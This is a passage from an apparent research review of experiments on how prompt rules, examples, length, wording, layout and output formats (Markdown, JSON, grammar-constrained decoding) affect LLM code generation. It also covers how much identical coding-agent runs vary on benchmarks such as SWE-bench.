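No row rises steadily from left to right. Of the 64 comparisons with prompt 1, six are statistically significant. Five are declines for the smallest model in Java, and the sixth is a gain for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen with prompt 4.

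Most of the other differences look like noise. Prompt 2, which adds the signature rule, has the best score in six of the eight rows at temperature 0 but in only one at temperature 1, so the results don't consistently favor that rule. Changing the temperature while keeping prompt 1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's Python score from 48 to 59 functions, a larger change than adding any rule to prompt 1 made at temperature 0.

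GPT-OSS-20B solved 48.7% to 50.4% of the Java functions and 33.9% to 34.8% of the Python ones within five attempts, whichever prompt it had, so the rules hardly affected how many functions it could solve at all. Prompt 5 raised its single-attempt Java score at temperature 1 from 37.8% to 42.6%, while its pass@5 stayed at 48.7%. The gain is 11 functions and is not significant. If it is real, it is a gain in stability.

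Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that extra rules overload small models and can pull larger ones away from what the tests check. Their one detailed example points to a simpler reason. The Java method `readFrom` must copy a stream of bytes into a buffer that belongs to a class. The class stores the bytes in a plain array and tracks its position in fields called `pointer` and `size`. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen evidently had to guess this:

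- With prompts 1 and 2 it wrote identical code that treated the buffer as a different type of object.
- With prompt 3 it used an array but reset a field called `position`.
- With prompt 4 it wrote the same code as with prompt 3, minus the line that resets `position`, and passed.
- With prompt 5 it reset a field called `readPointer`.

Even the one program that passed is flawed, because it assumes that the whole stream arrives in a single read. The model could not have learned the field names from any general rule. A sentence listing them would probably have helped more than all four rules together.

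### Fixed examples and the Java results

The rules had a much larger effect when the prompt also contained examples. The next table gives Java scores at temperature 0, first for prompt 1 and then for whichever of the five prompts scored highest.

| Java, temperature 0 | No examples | Three fixed examples | Three similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 32.6 / 35.7 | 29.6 / 35.2 | 26.1 / 31.7 |
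| Qwen 7B | 32.6 / 36.5 | 13.0 / 28.7 | 12.2 / 21.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 37.4 / 42.6 | 7.0 / 29.6 | 17.8 / 36.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 / 42.2 | 14.3 / 29.6 | 26.1 / 40.9 |

Three fixed examples cut the number of functions the largest Qwen model solved from 86 to 16. Adding the signature rule raised it to 39, and adding the error-handling rule as well raised it to 68. Cheng and Mastropaolo think that larger code models have already learned strong patterns for writing Java, and that unrelated examples compete with those patterns. The recovery under the signature rule suggests that the models were also copying the form of the examples instead of following the interface the task required, though a pass rate alone can't confirm that.

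The rules therefore mostly offset the harm done by the examples. In one case, the combination did better than leaving the examples out. GPT-OSS-20B solved 44.8% of the Java functions at temperature 1 with similar examples and prompt 5, compared with at most 42.6% without examples.

Cheng and Mastropaolo write that, with similar examples and five attempts, prompt 4 made the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's Java code 19 times as likely to be correct as prompt 1 did. This overstates the improvement, because the number of functions solved rose from 72 to 108, or 1.5 times as many. The 19 is a ratio of functions newly solved to functions newly failed, consistent with 38 of the former and 2 of the latter.

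Python scores barely moved. With prompt 1, for example, fixed examples lowered the largest Qwen model's score from 23.9% to 23.0%. Cheng and Mastropaolo attribute the difference between the languages to Java's explicit types and wordier syntax, which give a prompt more places to influence the code. But Java's extra sensitivity depends heavily on the examples. Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B's temperature-0 score varied across the five prompts by 4.3 points in Java and 7.4 in Python. With fixed examples, it varied by 15.2 points in Java and 3.0 in Python. The similar examples also came from a different collection for each language, so example quality may explain part of the gap.

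### Urgency, personas and security reminders

Adding text that wasn't about the programming task did no visible harm in experiments by Jadhav and colleagues. They told models that the request was important, or that production systems were down and jobs were at risk. Averaged over the other parts of their design, the emergency message raised pass@1 on HumanEval+, which has the HumanEval problems with many more tests, from 76.6% to 80.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 88.7% to 89.1% for GPT-4.1. Describing the model as a developer, even one with 15 years of experience, changed the average by less than 1.7 points for all four standard models.

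Jadhav and colleagues' main claim is that the GPT-4o models scored 3 to 12 points lower with a format, a persona and an urgency message combined than the separate effects predict. This means that the separate gains did not add together, not that the combined prompts did 12 points worse than a plain one. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2% with all three additions, against a prediction of 85.4%. It scored 73.8% with the plain prompt, and the prediction was higher because two of the additions had raised the score when used alone. GPT-4o scored 79.3% with the plain prompt and between 79.3% and 87.8% with the combinations.

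The prediction is also sensitive to error in the plain prompt's score, because it adds the scores of the three single-addition prompts and subtracts the plain prompt's score twice. If the plain prompt happened to score three points too low in its one run, every prediction would be six points too high.

Reminders to write secure code are harder to judge, because ordinary tests don't measure security. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of web applications, tests whether the programs work, and then attacks them. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs 60% of the time, and on average the attacks succeeded against more than half of each model's working programs. A reminder could make a program much safer without changing its pass rate. It could also lower the pass rate, for instance by making a program reject input that the tests expect it to accept.

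The closest evidence on any harm from defensive code comes from Cheng and Mastropaolo's rule about invalid inputs, a general instruction to write such code. Without examples, moving from prompt 2 to prompt 3 lowered the score, usually slightly, in 11 of 16 comparisons, including all four Python comparisons at temperature 0. CoderEval's test scores would also reflect any harm from defensive code but little of the protection it adds.

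### How many rules can a model obey at once?

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, added one to six style rules to 500 Python exercises from MBPP. The rules covered things like indentation, docstrings and the length of variable names. As the rules accumulated, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable, but the share that passed and also obeyed every rule fell sharply.

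Compliance fell most for the rule setting a maximum line length. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside the other five, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. Harada and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of rules. But another of the six rules requires the MIT licence notice, a long legal text, and a model that pastes in the notice without wrapping it will break the line limit, even though the two rules are compatible.

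*Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that performance on its 530 coding problems falls as the number of instructions rises. However, the problems differ across instruction counts, so those with more instructions may be harder for other reasons.

Tests with much longer lists of rules ask models to write prose rather than code. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models for a business report that included up to 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best models included 68% of them. When *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the reports, compliance was 92% to 100% with ten required words and 7% to 69% with 500.

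Newer models far exceed that limit. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize concludes that developers can now write prompts with thousands of instructions, but concedes that including words is only a proxy for following rules.

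*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints of 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 satisfied all the constraints in a prompt at least half the time only when there were six or fewer, and Claude Opus 4.7 only when there were five or fewer. Twelve of the 15 models fell below that rate at three or fewer constraints.

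Two differences explain most of the gap between 5,000 and six. Arize counts the share of words included, so a score of 99% leaves about 50 of 5,000 words missing, while Vasileva counts only perfect answers. A required word also needs to appear only once, whereas a limit on every sentence applies throughout the text. Vasileva found that, with each constraint added, compliance fell twice as fast for structural constraints as for lexical ones. Coding agents seem to have a similar difficulty. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), their odds of following a standing rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function they wrote.

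The chance of following every rule falls quickly as rules are added, because the chances of following each one multiply. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. If they were fully independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all ten of ten rules only about 60% of the time. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked for short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid. The second column below shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 followed them all. The third shows the success rate per rule that would produce this result if failures were independent.

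| Number of rules | All rules obeyed | Implied success per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | below about 94% |

A model can therefore follow each individual rule most of the time and still break at least one rule in three quarters of its answers. In Vasileva's tests, asking models to plan before writing made no difference, and letting them correct themselves or try five times helped them satisfy only one or two more constraints.

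The content of a rule can matter more than its position in a long list. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Two rules per task went against what a model would normally do, such as a ban on a popular library. Models failed one of 988 checks on the ordinary rules and 46 of 494 checks on the rules that went against their normal behavior. Most of the 46 failures came from two web-page tasks. On one of them, models ignored a ban on inline styling in 19 of 21 runs.

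Five of the failures came from a task with contradictory rules. It required CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in a separate file, but also required the answer to be a single file. No model could obey both rules, however short the prompt.

### Padding a prompt with irrelevant text

Adding rules changes what the model is asked to do as well as the prompt's length, so experiments with rules can't isolate the effect of length. The correlation between long descriptions and varying output can't either, because it probably reflects harder tasks. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) comes closer by testing two reasoning models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, presenting each one alone, alongside long irrelevant text, in a multi-turn conversation, or with a second problem in the same prompt. Inputs could reach 32,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-27B and 28,000 for gpt-oss-120b.

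| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B: solved | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b: solved | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
| Long irrelevant text | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |
| Two problems together | 78% and 78% | 16,302 | 51% and 86% | 7,675 |

The irrelevant text lowered scores by one or two points, which is close to what chance could produce with 1,055 problems. It had a much larger effect on the models' reasoning, which became 24% shorter in one and 33% shorter in the other. The models evidently did not need much of that reasoning on these problems, though they might need more of it on harder ones.

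Adding a second problem to the prompt reduced accuracy far more, with gpt-oss-120b solving only 51% of one of the two sets. The extra text gave the model more work, and it had to divide its answer between two tasks. For prompts of this size, competing demands seem to be a bigger risk than length.

Eliav tested recall from very long prompts with an invented encyclopedia of solar systems, guilds and creatures, whose facts no model could have seen in training. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models found at least 98% of the facts. At the largest size, nominally 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash found at least 93%, while Claude Sonnet 5 found between 67% and 87%, depending on the text's layout. In one layout, three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers were refusals on the grounds that there was too little information.

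Length didn't determine the result even there. The plain-text version of the encyclopedia was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens for the nominal 128,000-token slice, but Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in it, compared with 82% to 87% in the three longer versions.

Code is harder to handle at length than isolated facts, because a change in one function can depend on several others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark on which nine models got substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens, although their advertised limits ranged from 128,000 to a million. They did worst at understanding how pieces of code relate. *LongCodeBench* (2025), which has models explain and repair real code in up to a million tokens of context, also found that performance often drops as the context grows. Both benchmarks require the model to use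 some of the surrounding code, so the drop combines the effect of extra text with the difficulty of finding and connecting the relevant parts.

### Saying the same thing in fewer words

If length alone did harm, shortening a prompt without changing its content should improve the result. Tang wrote the six rules for each task in three ways: full sentences (428 characters on average), brief prose (154) and a row of tags (122). In the tagged version, `[!D]NO DND LIB` replaced a sentence forbidding libraries for drag-and-drop. Models obeyed 97.0% of the rules written as full sentences, 96.3% in brief prose and 97.2% as tags. The test could have detected a difference of about three percentage points between the tags and the full sentences, but found none. Tang checked the rules by matching patterns in the code and did not test whether the programs worked.

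The tags shortened the rules by 71% and the whole prompt by 25% to 30%. The saving for the whole prompt shrinks when rules make up less of it, and Tang estimates it would be about 3.5% in a 4,000-token prompt with 200 tokens of rules. Tang also tried writing the rules in Classical Chinese, which packs a lot of meaning into few characters, but this saved only 4.6% because the model's vocabulary splits each of those characters into several tokens.

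Shortening the code in a prompt works well if the relevant parts are kept. *LongCodeZip* (2025) ranks the functions in a long file by their relevance to the request and keeps the best ones. It made prompts 4.3 times shorter while keeping most of the performance, and cut generation time from 15.7 to 6.6 seconds. On a code-completion task with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rival methods mostly did little better than keeping parts at random, and letting them keep more text hardly raised their scores. LongCodeZip gained most from keeping more text when less than 10% of the original remained. Above 10%, it had already included the most relevant functions, and the rest of the file added little.

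## Experiments that change wording, layout and response requirements

Tang's test of shorter rules kept the content fixed and changed only its form. Other experiments apply this to whole prompts, keeping the task fixed while rewording the description, organizing it under headings, or asking for the answer in a different format. Any edit can flip a borderline answer, so a fair test compares the change in results after an edit with the change from rerunning the original prompt.

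### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, measured how much the generated code changes when the prompt's wording changes. They used 20 older LeetCode problems, 20 that appeared in March 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 22 open-ended tasks of their own, such as simulations and games. They altered each prompt in three ways. One script replaced a chosen share of the characters with neighbouring keys on the keyboard, another replaced a share of the words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and Gemini wrote paraphrases.

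Paleyes and colleagues ran each version of the prompt five times at temperature 0 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared every program from the altered prompt with every program from the original, scoring the similarity of their syntax trees from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The first step of each test left the prompt unchanged, so it measures how much the programs vary between reruns.

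With unaltered prompts, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had similarity scores of about 0.9, and the other two models varied more. Similarity fell quickly as typos increased, then levelled off near 0.3 once 60% of the characters were wrong. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms caused a sharp drop, and replacing more caused only a slow decline. Even with the heaviest replacement, Gemini stayed above 0.6, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended just below 0.5. Paraphrasing had a similar effect.

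When 10% of characters are wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error, and when 60% are wrong, 99% do. Real prompts have typo rates at the low end of this range, where the code changed fastest as typos increased.

Sensitivity to prompt changes varied greatly by task. On the open-ended tasks, programs from the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only 0.7, and changing 10% of the prompt lowered it to below 0.5. On the new LeetCode problems, similarity fell that far only after changes to more than half of the prompt. The old LeetCode problems were the least sensitive, probably because the models had seen them in training and could recognise them from a few remaining words.

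Paleyes and colleagues did not test whether any of the programs worked. The typographical errors that Akli and colleagues introduced lowered correctness on HumanEval by only about one point, so small errors in a prompt may often change which program a model writes without changing whether it passes the tests. Some of the synonyms probably changed the task as well, since WordNet gives "tilt" as a synonym of "list".

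Rewording a prompt to make it clearer can also make the code less reliable. Thureck and colleagues had a small model, Mistral 7B, rewrite HumanEval's descriptions for clarity, then ran each new version through GPT-4o ten times. The average pass rate fell from 0.886 to 0.748, and the number of problems that failed all ten times rose from 6 to 30. They suspect that Mistral adapted the text to its own training data, which suited GPT-4o less well. A simpler explanation is that Mistral dropped or distorted some requirements, which they may have missed because they checked only a sample of its rewrites. This would better explain the problems that failed every time, since wording that was only harder for GPT-4o to interpret would more likely cause occasional failures.

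### The same prompt as JSON, Markdown and YAML

Thureck and colleagues also kept the wording and changed only the layout, using JSON, Markdown and YAML, which shows structure by indentation. Each version had the same nine labelled fields, such as signature, description and examples, even when some were empty. The table covers ten runs of each of the 164 problems.

| Layout | Average pass rate | Problems passed every time | Problems passed only sometimes | Problems with ten identical answers |
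|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.886 | 123 | 35 | 14 |
| JSON | 0.901 | 131 | 25 | 26 |
| Markdown | 0.890 | 129 | 27 | 22 |
| YAML | 0.873 | 120 | 35 | 21 |

None of the differences in pass rate is significant. The text of the answers did become more similar, averaging 0.842 for JSON against 0.787 for the original. The gains for JSON and YAML are statistically significant but small.

Thureck and colleagues credit the labels, which were the same in every prompt. But within each layout, all ten runs of a problem had the same prompt, so using the same labels across problems can't directly explain this. Another possibility is that the original prompt looks like an unfinished Python file, and GPT-4o copied its docstring into some answers but not others. The answer lengths fit this idea, since they varied more from run to run with the original prompts (standard deviation 44 characters) than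 with JSON (28).

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between four formats for reference material that agents looked up in files. In the experiment, 11 models wrote database queries using a description of the database's tables in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed to save tokens. Accuracy for the agents that looked up the description in files was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON.

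Some models appeared to do much better with certain layouts. Llama 4 Maverick got 71% right with Markdown and 51% with JSON. But the design implies only about 100 answers per model and layout, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of up to 9 points between the best and worst of four equally good layouts. The gaps for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.8 to 5.4 points, well within that range. The accuracy gap between those three models and the open ones was 21 points.

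The layout of code inside the prompt seems to matter just as little. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) tested models on unfinished code with and without its usual formatting and found mostly minor differences in pass@1. GPT-4o's Python score rose from 66.4% to 71.5% without the formatting.

Experiments that report a large benefit from structure have often added detail as well. In *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), prompts improved with a checklist beat raw ones, most of all in coding. The checklist made people specify details, such as the programming language, that the raw prompts left out.

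### Five ways to describe one system to an agent

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested specification layout on a larger job, a task-management server with seven components and 25 routes. The specification came as ordinary prose, text-based Mermaid diagrams with numbered constraints, an OpenAPI description, a C4 architecture model, or TypeScript interfaces with rules. Each of six models built the server three times from each version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results from 1 to 10.

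| Model | Prose | Best of the other four | Gap between best and worst of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 (Mermaid) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 (TypeScript) | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 (OpenAPI) | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.08 | 6.92 (Mermaid) | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 (OpenAPI) | 2.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 (C4) | 1.08 |

Canedo concludes that structure hardly matters for the strongest models and makes up for weakness in the others. The first claim is sound, because Sonnet's three runs with the Mermaid version alone scored 7.25, 8.75 and 9.50, a far wider spread than the 0.17-point difference between formats.

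The second half is less certain. Judging by how much the runs varied, five equally good formats would typically show a gap of about 1.0 points on Sonnet and 1.2 on Haiku. Only Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro show clearly larger gaps, and Gemini's comes from a score of 4.50 with TypeScript, the format that worked best for GPT-5. Still, prose came last for three of the four weaker models and second to last for the other, which is unlikely to be chance alone.

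Canedo's most striking result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 33% of the routes with the prose version and 100% with TypeScript. Its scores for the five formats were 33%, 33%, 33%, 67% and 100%. With three runs per format, these exact thirds probably mean that each run covered either all the routes or none. If so, the improvement is from one successful run out of three to all three.

The formats also differ in content, although Canedo describes them as equivalent. The TypeScript version gives the exact inputs and outputs of every function, and the OpenAPI version adds a formal definition of every request and response. A weak model may benefit from those details rather than from the notation.

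In a separate test, Sonnet scored 5.08 when given the functional requirements without any architecture, compared with 8.42 when given the prose specification. Much of that gap comes from the grading, which gives credit for matching an architecture the agent had never seen. The agent still covered all 25 routes.

### Every combination of five techniques

Advice on prompting often recommends several techniques at once, which makes it hard to know which of them works. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, separated the effects of different techniques with a full factorial design. They tested all 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations of five prompt elements, each either included or left out. Comparing the 16 versions that include an element with the 16 that don't gives an estimate of its effect, and the design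 also shows whether two elements help or hinder each other.

The CodePromptEval dataset combines the 32 versions with 221 Python functions from CoderEval, making 7,072 prompts. The researchers first removed any examples or other extras from the original descriptions. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small answered every prompt three times at temperature 0.2.

| Element | What it adds | Effect on correctness |
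|---|---|---|
| Signature | The function's first line | Positive for all three models |
| Examples | Two inputs with their outputs, one typical and one edge case | Positive for GPT-4o and Llama 3, not significant for Mistral |
| Step-by-step reasoning | An instruction to think in steps | Not significant |
| Persona | A developer who follows good practice | Not significant |
| Packages | The libraries and local files available | Not significant |

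GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% with the reasoning instruction alone to 57.5% with a signature and examples, a difference of about 23 functions out of 221. Rerunning all 7,072 prompts changed GPT-4o's total of correct programs by about 12, which implies that a single version's score varies by about one point between runs. The ten-point gap is therefore real, but many of the smaller differences between versions are too small to distinguish from this variation. Combining techniques added little. Adding examples and the reasoning instruction to a signature gained 0.1 points, and using all five elements did worse than the signature and examples alone.

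The two elements that worked, the function signature and the examples, are the ones that describe the task. Without a signature, models often guessed the wrong number or order of arguments, or missed that the function belonged to a class, which Python signals with a first parameter called `self`. Khojah and colleagues corrected the function's name before testing, so the signature helped with more than the name. The examples helped mostly because the descriptions left out edge cases or the output format.

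The wording of an element could also mislead the models. The package list originally began "The function uses the following packages", and models then used packages that the function didn't need. Khojah and colleagues changed the wording to say the function "has access to (but does not necessarily use)" them, which reduced the problem. With the final wording, models still made some calls to functions that the local packages did not contain.

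The persona made the code slightly better in style but slightly less correct. The study didn't compare the three answers to each prompt with one another, so it doesn't show whether a signature makes code more stable.

It also tested no reasoning models, and the closest evidence on them is hard to interpret. Jadhav and colleagues found that o3-mini solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ with the plain prompt and between 77% and 92% with every version that added a format, persona or urgency message. Their suggestion that a required output format gives the model a useful template alongside its hidden reasoning doesn't explain why a persona and an urgent tone, which provide no template, each raised the score by at least 20 points. More likely, o3-mini sometimes answered the plain prompt in a form that the extraction script mishandled, or the single run at temperature 1 scored low by chance. The result is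 therefore not good evidence that reasoning models write better code inside JSON.

### Getting the code out of the answer

Many response requirements exist so that software can read the answer, but the model may not follow them exactly. Thureck and colleagues told GPT-4o to output only the function and its imports, but it still sometimes put Markdown markers around the code, which their script had to remove.

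Markdown marks the start and end of a code block with three backticks. If the code itself contains three backticks, as a script that writes a documentation file might, they close the block early. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for these boundary errors, cites bug reports about nested blocks from users of VS Code and Open WebUI. A script that extracts the first complete block would get only part of the program, and the test would record a coding failure.

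Coding tools often ask for an edit instead of a whole file, which saves tokens but requires the model to identify exactly what to replace. The leaderboard for Aider, a terminal coding assistant, therefore reports the share of well-formed edits separately from the share of tasks solved. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 produced well-formed edits in 95.1% of cases and solved 79.6% of 225 tasks. When o3 only planned the change and GPT-4.1 wrote the edits, all the edits were well formed and the pair solved 82.7% of the tasks at a lower cost. The gain is about seven tasks, so it could be chance, but removing the malformed edits is useful either way.

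Requirements can also make the text of the answers more alike, as the request for concise code did at temperature 0.

### Code wrapped in JSON

Software can read JSON easily, but JSON is awkward for code because the whole program has to fit into a single quoted string. Every line break becomes `\n`, and every double quotation mark inside the code needs a backslash, so `print("hi")` becomes `"print(\"hi\")"`.

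For *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024), Aider asked models for the same code in Markdown and in JSON, five times each. Pass rates, listed in Willison's (2024) post of the same title, fell from 60.5% with Markdown to 54.1% with JSON for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 60.6% to 51.1% for DeepSeek-Coder V2. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o hardly changed, at 60.0% and 59.6%. Aider found syntax errors from quoting and escaping the code, and also signs that the models solved problems less well when they had to manage the format.

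Jadhav and colleagues later found a smaller effect. They requested each format in the prompt, without using any feature that enforces it. Each figure is the average pass@1 on HumanEval+ over nine combinations of persona and urgency.

| Model | Free form | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
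| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

XML tags can surround code without changing most of it, which may be why XML did better than JSON on the two older models. On the two newer models, the formats differ by about a point at most. JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's average score, but the effect depended on the rest of the prompt. Adding only the JSON request to the plain prompt raised the model's score from 73.8% to 79.3%.

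### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A model asked for JSON usually produces it but can also add a stray sentence or an extra field. The alternative is to enforce the format during generation, which is called grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed. At each step, the decoder checks which tokens could come next under those rules and sets the probability of all the others to zero:

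$$p_{\text{enforced}}(x_t) \propto p(x_t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ fits the grammar}]$$

The last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the four tokens have probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1. If the grammar rules out the first token, the other probabilities rise to about 0.56, 0.39 and 0.05.

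This check covers only the next token, so it can push a model into an answer that it would rarely write. Suppose a model would start with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. The grammar permits both, but only 1% of what the model would write after A fits the grammar, while everything it would write after B does. This means 92% of the model's well-formed answers start with B. The constrained decoder still picks A 90% of the time and then forces the model into a continuation that had a very low probability.

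Researchers have put much effort into correcting this distortion. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested how much of the harm it causes, using mathematics, science and logic questions. Across six open models, asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the instruction, which a better decoder can't fix. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Aider similarly separates planning from editing.

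Asking three newer commercial models for a format lowered their scores little or not at all. However, GPT-5.4 nano scored 59.4 points lower on mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, though slightly higher when it enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues did not test code, where the need to escape characters may add a difficulty that short mathematical answers don't have.

Armin Ronacher describes how constrained decoding would help Pi, a coding tool that edits files by replacing exact pieces of text. Each replacement in its JSON request should contain only the fields `oldText` and `newText`. A constrained decoder can block an invented field such as `in_file`, whereas an unconstrained model relies only on patterns learned in training to avoid one. But no grammar for the request can ensure that the file contains the text in `oldText`.

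Enforcing JSON doesn't guarantee valid code either, because the program is inside a string, which may contain broken Python. Preventing syntax errors requires a grammar for Python, and that guarantee holds only if the answer finishes before it reaches the length limit. A decoder that also tracks types could prevent more errors, such as returning a string from `second_largest`, whose signature specifies an integer. It would still accept `return sorted(values)[-2]`, which is valid Python and has the right type but returns 9 for `[9, 9, 7]` when the intended answer is 7.

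## Trials with coding agents: context files and run-to-run variation

Most of the experiments described so far scored one answer to one prompt, but a coding agent works in a loop. The model reads the prompt and outputs an action, such as a code search or a test run. A program carries out the action and appends the result to the text, which the model rereads before choosing its next action. Fixing one bug can take more than 50 of these steps, so the developer's words soon make up a small part of what the model reads.

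The agent's loop amplifies small differences between runs. Once two runs diverge, the agent may open different files or get different error messages in each, and every later step builds on that information. But the agent also has chances to recover, because it can learn from a failed test that something is wrong.

### One different step

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. The agent edits the project, and hidden tests check the result. One issue asked for a way to loop directly over `Paginator`, a class in the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django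 source code".

The first of these runs guessed which file held the class and searched only there. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new method at a point that broke the file's syntax. The other run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to token 94. This link is hard to prove from one pair of runs, since an agent that has found the right file can still make a good edit.

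The measurements of where runs diverge are firmer. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for agent work, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in runs of thousands of tokens. Greedy decoding, used at temperature 0, delayed the split, but numerical noise on the servers still made the runs diverge.

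### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two agent programs at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, making 60,000 attempts. The success rates of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, which means that two runs of the same agent typically differ by about 1.7 points. Detecting a real gain of two points takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

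In one agent program, setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation of its scores unchanged at 1.0.

The overall score also hides much larger changes on individual tasks.

| Model and agent program | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
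| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview had mixed results over five attempts on 37% of tasks, and Devstral 2 on 27% (the second-to-last column minus the last). Each model solved its remaining tasks either every time or never. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, DeepSWE-preview would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and under 1% all five times.

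*SWE-agent* (2024) reports an older result with the same contrast. Its agent, using GPT-4, ran six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, and 32.7% in at least one run.

Results can vary far more on larger jobs. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) used 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, where every task builds on the one before. An agent gets two attempts at a task, and if both fail, the remaining tasks in that project count as failures. After a failed attempt, the WatchPoint system inspects the running web page and reports what it finds to the agent. Yang and colleagues compared first attempts with and without the system, using the same model at temperature 0 in both cases. The two attempts had different results, one passing and the other failing, on 11.5% of tasks for MiniMax M2.7 and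 12.7% for GLM-5.

They treat all these changes as noise, since WatchPoint acts only after a first attempt has failed. But when it helps the agent solve an early task, the agent gets to try later tasks it would otherwise have skipped, so WatchPoint itself causes some of the changes. The projects where it was switched off make a cleaner comparison. In one of these, built with the web framework Next.js, the agent solved half the tasks in one run and none in the other. Yang and colleagues' logs show several causes outside the model. A test server sometimes started too slowly for the agent's first request, commands hit a 60-second limit, and directory listings came back in a different order.

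*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single task. An agent has to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times with the same prompt.

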